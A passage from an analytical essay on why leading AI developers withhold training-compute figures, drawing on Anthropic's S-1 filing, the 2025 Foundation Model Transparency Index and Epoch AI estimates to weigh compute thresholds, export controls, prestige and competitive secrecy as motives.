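The outside count had missed a lot. The arrangements without fixed amounts presumably include the AMD contract and a group of deals for Google's chips, which Tom's Hardware put at $125 billion to $150 billion. Without those, the Tom's Hardware list adds up to about $637 billion, almost $260 billion less than Anthropic's own total. Some of the gap may come from deals that Anthropic hadn't described or had only just signed.

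The table of contractual obligations had been blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the first public version. Its categories changed between versions, which National Law Review takes as a sign that Anthropic was still working out how to classify its contracts. The SEC's staff may also have asked for changes, as they often do. Either explanation could account for the blanks without Anthropic having wanted to hide the total, and the company filled in the table within a week, before setting a price range for the shares.

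Some readers made the same accusation about the third-quarter results, which were also missing at first. Mowshowitz (2026) rejected this in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, because Anthropic published the document only 26 days after the quarter ended and wasn't equipped to prepare full accounts of that standard so quickly. National Law Review adds that a company with something to hide could have presented its results up to June without leaving conspicuous blanks for September. Under SEC rules, the June accounts would also have become too old on 13 November, so Anthropic couldn't have delayed the September accounts for long.

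A developer that withholds a compute figure in a blog post faces no such deadline.

### Did the filing correct earlier figures?

If earlier accounts of Anthropic's finances had been badly exaggerated, the S-1 should have shown it. For the compute costs it mostly confirmed them.

Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to R&D and $2.7 billion to serving customers. Anthropic later reported in its filings that it had spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year. To reach the estimated total, it would have had to spend about $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible because it spent about $2.1 billion in the quarter before and $3.3 billion in the quarter after. The estimated split also looks about right, since serving customers accounted for 40% of the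 total in the press reports and at most 44% in Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2025.

Anthropic had been cautious with its private investors too. It reportedly projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter of 2026, and later reported $11.6 billion and $974 million. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't seem to have made Anthropic more truthful about money than it already was, but it did lead the company to make the figures official and disclose the details of the contracts.

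Liability also led Anthropic to disclose information that rivals could use. It reported that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027. Its third-quarter costs were $9.86 billion, or about $39 billion at an annual rate. A competitor can infer from these figures that Anthropic's computing will grow a great deal in 2027, instead of guessing, as OpenAI did in its April memo to investors. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might gain insight into its compute requirements that "could inform their competitive strategies".

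Anthropic published its spending anyway, because investors could hardly value the company without that information. It was legally free to keep each model's compute secret, and had a competitive reason to do so.

### Why going public can make a company quieter

US law restricts what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares. If it promotes itself too enthusiastically before it files, the SEC may treat the publicity as an illegal offer, and buyers may be able to demand their money back. Anthropic announced its confidential draft registration statement on 1 June 2026 in two short paragraphs. It said it hadn't yet set the price or number of shares, and didn't mention its models or compute.

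An executive's remarks to an interviewer can end up in the company's prospectus. In 2004, shortly before Google's IPO, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders, and the company added the full text to its registration statement. The founders' casual remarks then carried the same liability as the accounts. A chief executive who knows this has a good reason not to tell an interviewer how many gigawatts the company will soon have.

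Liability also discourages careful estimates. Honest calculations of training compute can disagree, and a company can be liable under Section 11 even for an honest mistake. It could protect itself by giving a range and explaining its method, but no rule requires the figure, so its lawyers would probably question including it. Spending is much safer to report because auditors check it.

These restrictions don't prevent every disclosure. Anthropic made its statement about 10^26 FLOP during its quiet period, but that kind of statement is safe because it leaves room for error. If a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's estimate could be off by a factor of three and the statement would still be true.

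## What does the pattern of disclosure show about which pressure is strongest?

A developer might withhold a compute figure because of regulators, export controls or rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which from the missing figure alone. But each pressure should produce a different pattern in which developers withhold figures, when they started and what they publish instead. The effects should also differ between open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which customers can use only through a service.

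| If this pressure dominated | The record should look like this |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Silence begins with the laws. Developers clearly below a threshold publish their figures, and reported figures bunch just under it. |
| Export controls | Chinese developers disclose least, especially about their chips. American developers have no reason to be silent. |
| Prestige | Developers publish high figures for individual models, and those with the largest runs publish most readily. |
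| Secrecy towards rivals | Leading developers of closed models are silent in every country, and about design and data as well as compute. Developers of open models say more. |

Most developers probably have several of these reasons at once, so the useful evidence is whatever fits one row and not the others.

### What 13 companies disclosed

The most systematic record of disclosure is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on each company's flagship model in May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

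Nine indicators cover compute. Six are about the final training run: total compute, duration, hardware, energy, carbon emissions and water. The other three cover total compute including R&D, who provided the chips, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

| Company | Model | Country | Release | Compute score (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | US | Open | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | US | Closed | 9 |
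| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | China | Open | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Israel | Open | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | US | Open | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | China | Open | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | US | Closed | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | US | Closed | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | US | Closed | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | US | Closed | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | US | Closed | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | France | Closed | 0 |
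| OpenAI | o3 | US | Closed | 0 |

Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned their single point by saying they used their own chips. Meta earned a second point for disclosing its carbon emissions. DeepSeek also disclosed its hardware, the length of the training run and how it allocated compute internally.

Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, stated the compute of a final training run, and neither had much to lose by doing so. IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run at $2 million, and Writer said it had spent about $6 million on compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, those sums buy about 1.4 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are under the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and far below the largest runs, so publishing didn't trigger the heavier duties, and leading developers could learn little from it.

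The total-compute indicator is strict, so a company can score zero even when outsiders can estimate its training compute. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta failed it, but all three released their models' parameters and disclosed the size of their training data, so anyone can make the parameter-based estimate by multiplying the two. Counting those three, five of the 13 companies either stated their training compute or published the figures needed for that estimate, and the other eight did neither.

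The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only nine unchanged, and they made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

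Some of the decline is real, though. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse in the second, and some left out facts about their new models that they had given for old ones. AI21 Labs reported a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no total in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. It was widely known in the industry that Microsoft supplied OpenAI, so the omission probably kept very little secret.

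### Open and closed, Chinese and American

The following percentages are average compute scores for each group. The last column leaves out IBM and Writer, whose perfect scores distort several of the comparisons.

| Group | Average compute score | Without IBM and Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Open models (5 companies) | 40% | 25% |
| Closed models (8) | 17% | 5% |
| US companies (9) | 28% | 8% |
| Chinese companies (2) | 28% | 28% |
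| Sell mainly to businesses (4) | 58% | 17% |
| Sell to businesses and consumers (7) | 11% | 11% |
| Sell mainly to consumers (2) | 11% | 11% |

We would expect the gap in disclosure between open and closed models if developers withheld compute figures to keep information from rivals. A company that lets rivals download its model has already revealed the parameter count and design, so publishing its training compute gives them less new information. It may also disclose more because it employs people who like publishing.

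The Chinese companies disclosed as much about compute as the American ones on average, and more if IBM and Writer are excluded. That counts against export controls as the main cause of silence. But the sample includes only two Chinese companies, both with open models, and DeepSeek's good score was for a model it said it had trained on lawful H800 chips. DeepSeek has since become less open. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 open releases on 24 of the index's indicators, restricted to pre-training. DeepSeek scored 6 for each of its first three entries, then 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash in 2026. Also in 2026, Unemployment Labs found Blackwell patterns in two DeepSeek models. Export controls may therefore matter more now than they did in 2025, although most of the 24 indicators aren't about chips.

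Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more documentation because they take on some of a model's risk. This is plausible, but nearly all of the compute gap comes from IBM and Writer. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored one out of nine.

Several companies explained why they withheld information. Google wrote that FLOP totals, combined with parameter counts, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and added that they might help malicious actors reverse-engineer its models. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary. These explanations are weak evidence of the companies' motives, since a company trying to avoid regulators would presumably also cite competition.

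A better clue is what else these companies withhold. OpenAI scored zero on compute, on the properties of its training data and on basic facts about the model, but 80% on the safeguards it had added. Google also scored zero on data properties and model information. A company worried only about a compute threshold would have to hide the parameter count and the amount of data, but it would have no reason to hide the model's architecture or the mix of subjects in its data. A company worried about rivals would hide all of it. (Fear of copyright lawsuits could account for some of the secrecy about data.)

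### How often do developers give the figure or its ingredients?

Epoch AI's database of notable models covers many more developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that 44 of 70 notable base models for 2023 (63%) had a known training compute value. Many values in the database are Epoch AI's own estimates from partial information, so the share of developers who stated their compute is presumably lower.

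*Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) used the same database to track disclosure across 754 models from 2010 to early 2025. It examined whether outsiders could estimate a model's environmental impact, and it counted a model as indirectly disclosed if the developer had published compute data or released the parameters. Its rates therefore overstate compute reporting. Only 17% of models from 2010 to 2018 qualified. Transparency improved from 2019 to 2022 and then declined, and by early 2025 developers disclosed nothing usable for most new notable models.

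For the largest models, the differences between developers are stark. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP, with its basis for each estimate. Sorting them by that basis gives this table:

| Basis of the estimate | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | 1 | Inflection |
| Parameters and amount of training data | 7 | Meta (2), Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Z.ai |
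| Hardware, duration, cost or comparisons, sometimes with test scores | 8 | Mistral (2), xAI (2), Anthropic, Google, Inflection, OpenAI |
| Test scores | 7 | OpenAI (3), Anthropic (2), Google, Z.ai |
| Judgement from the model's abilities or the developer's resources | 10 | Google (4), OpenAI (4), Anthropic (2) |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33 models, and Epoch AI couldn't calculate training compute from parameters and data for any of them. It could for three of the four Chinese models. These counts don't prove what each developer published, because some of the inputs may come from the press and Epoch AI may have missed a statement. Even so, such a large difference makes it unlikely that export controls are the dominant pressure.

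This pattern is also the opposite of what prestige would produce, because the developers with the most compute would then be the keenest to publish it. The trend has continued since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the most capable models as now the least transparent. A United Nations University summary names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for some of their most resource-intensive systems.

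### Silence without an obvious motive

A need to protect secrets would explain why the leading developers don't disclose their training compute, but many developers with no secrets to protect don't disclose it either. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Developers reported the number of training chips for 7.9% of these models and the running time for 3.4%. Most of the models must be far below any threshold and of little interest to OpenAI's competitors.

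Islam and Zaman found something similar among better-documented open models. Only two of their 41 entries fully met the requirement for final-run compute, although 37 gave the size of the training data. From one release to the next, compute indicators got worse ten times and improved six times. In one of those declines, the documentation for OLMo 3 didn't meet the final-run compute requirement, though OLMo 2's had. The developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and code, so it's hard to see what it would gain by hiding a FLOP total. Someone probably just didn't write it down in the required form.

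The low disclosure rate from 2010 to 2018 supports the same conclusion. There were no compute thresholds or AI chip controls then, and few models were worth much money, yet most researchers didn't report enough detail for others to estimate their training compute. They had no reason to hide it and probably never thought of including it.

If 90% or more of ordinary developers omit their training compute out of indifference, then how often developers omit it is a poor measure of any pressure, and a leading developer's omission isn't strong evidence of a motive. Developers who used to publish the numbers and stopped, or who refuse to give them when asked, are more informative. Google has done both. It published much less about PaLM 2 than about PaLM, and it declined to give Wan and colleagues a FLOP total.

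### Did the silence begin with the laws?

The leading developers began withholding their training compute before governments set compute thresholds. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's figure in March 2023, citing competition and safety. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained at the scale of 10^25 FLOP. The thresholds came later, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, and in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act had no compute threshold.

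In March 2023, OpenAI could have expected some regulation, but it couldn't have known whether lawmakers would use training compute as the test or where they would set the threshold. It might still have preferred to say nothing about compute to keep its options open, so expecting regulation remains a possible motive. That explanation assumes more foresight than the competitive motive, which OpenAI stated at the time.

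US export controls do predate GPT-4, by five months, but they gave an American developer no reason to hide its compute.

The timing fits commercial competition much better. Luccioni and colleagues say the trend in transparency reversed after 2022. They link the reversal to the spread of commercial, proprietary models and name the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a possible trigger.

The threshold explanation also fits poorly with what happened in 2024. Several companies disclosed FLOP totals or hardware for the first time in the index's May 2024 edition, evidently because its researchers had asked them to write their own reports. That was seven months after the US order and in the same spring as the final votes on the AI Act. If the laws had been the main cause of silence, developers should have been disclosing less by then.

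The laws could still have made developers more secretive, even though they didn't start the secrecy. Mistral is the most suggestive case, because it is based in the EU and Epoch AI puts two of its models at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Mistral lost all 15 of its points for data, compute and other inputs. But over the same period, the researchers switched from scoring an open Mistral model to a closed one, and Mistral stopped writing its own report. Either change could account for much of the drop.

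Epoch AI doesn't think any image model had reached the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, so Midjourney could have published a figure below it, but the company still scored zero on compute. Meta, by contrast, released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, just as the AI Act was becoming law, with enough information for anyone to calculate its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

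### Do the figures bunch below 10^25?

A cluster of training compute figures just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold would be strong evidence that thresholds matter, because competition and prestige give a developer no reason to prefer 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's list shows no sign of developers avoiding the 10^25 threshold. Of the 25 models above it with a numerical estimate, six are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where avoidance should have left a gap. Epoch AI also mentions a few models slightly below the threshold, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9 × 10^24 and Meta's video model Movie Gen, but there are too few to call a cluster.

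Bunching could exist without showing up in Epoch AI's list. Epoch AI was looking for models above the threshold, so the list isn't a balanced sample of both sides. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't confidently rule out. A single judgement can also move a model across the threshold. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI entered it as 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that it must have used at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

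The larger problem is that the estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI labels a record "confident" if it expects the value to be right within a factor of three. For a model estimated at 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. At the recent pace, training compute takes roughly 18 months to grow that much. The less certain labels allow for errors of a factor of 10 or 30.

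Suppose 20 developers had all deliberately stopped at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, bunching just below the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI found that its estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If errors of that size were equally likely in either direction and followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about nine of the 20 developers would appear to exceed the threshold. About two would appear to fall between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^25, and about two more between 1.0 and 1.25 × 10^25. An analyst would see a smooth spread and conclude that the threshold had no effect.

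A proper test needs figures from developers, who have published almost none near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In Epoch AI's list, only Inflection-2's total, exactly 10^25, came directly from the developer. Inflection announced it in November 2023, before EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold.

The 10^26 threshold provides even less evidence. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models were below it, so some may have been above it, and one model above it is enough to trigger duties in California.

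### Why publish gigawatts but not FLOP?

OpenAI, Meta and xAI have all advertised their computing capacity while leaving out the FLOP used to train their leading models. A general fear of appearing to have large computing resources therefore cannot explain the omission.

The pattern also shows that prestige pushes developers to disclose compute, but usually not enough to make them publish a total for an individual model. Musk has boasted about compute more than anyone, and even xAI gave multiples of earlier models instead of a total. The clearest exception is Inflection, a young company that needed to prove it belonged among the leaders. It published 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which made it look large, and a few months later advertised that Inflection-2.5 had needed only 40% of GPT-4's compute, which made it look efficient.

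Three things could explain why the leaders treat power supply and training compute differently. Rivals learn less about how to build a model from its developer's power supply than from its training compute. The compute thresholds apply to FLOP, not gigawatts. And judging by the prospectuses, investors ask about capacity but rarely about a particular training run.

The timing makes it unlikely that thresholds caused the difference. It is harder to tell whether secrecy or lack of demand was the cause. Google refused to give Wan and colleagues the figure when they asked, which supports secrecy. But the thousands of undocumented models on Hugging Face suggest that lack of demand would be enough to stop many other developers from disclosing theirs.

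### How much can anyone infer from silence?

One well-dated case can be stronger evidence of developers' motives than a long list of silent companies, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose a leading developer would be silent with a probability of 95% if it mainly feared rivals, and 80% if it mainly feared thresholds. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely would move only to odds of about 1.2 to 1 in favour of rivals on learning that the developer was silent. Now suppose it would have been silent as early as March 2023 with a probability of 60% if it feared rivals, but only 10% if it feared thresholds. Learning that it was silent by then would move the odds from even to 6 to 1.

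The conclusions that rest on dates and comparisons are therefore the safest. The thresholds didn't start the leading developers' silence, and prestige hasn't been strong enough to end it. It's also fairly safe to say that Chinese developers weren't the most secretive about the amount of compute up to mid-2025, though that could have changed since. The evidence that secrecy is the strongest pressure on the leaders is good but less direct. It consists of the gap between open and closed models, how much else the leaders withhold, and their own explanations. Part of the same pattern could come from developers habitually not bothering to disclose.

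This evidence can't show how often developers misreport. Wan and colleagues scored whether a company had disclosed a figure, without training logs to check it against, so the perfect scores of IBM and Writer rest largely on the companies' own word. Outside estimates wouldn't catch a moderate lie either, because a developer that reported half its true figure would still be within Epoch AI's average error of 2.2 times. We would therefore expect to see no proven false FLOP totals even if several developers had lied.

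Outsiders can check compute figures best for open models, because they can at least count the parameters. False figures would be hardest to detect for closed models, but the leading developers of those models rarely publish any figures. Any false totals from them would more likely be in confidential documents they gave to a regulator.
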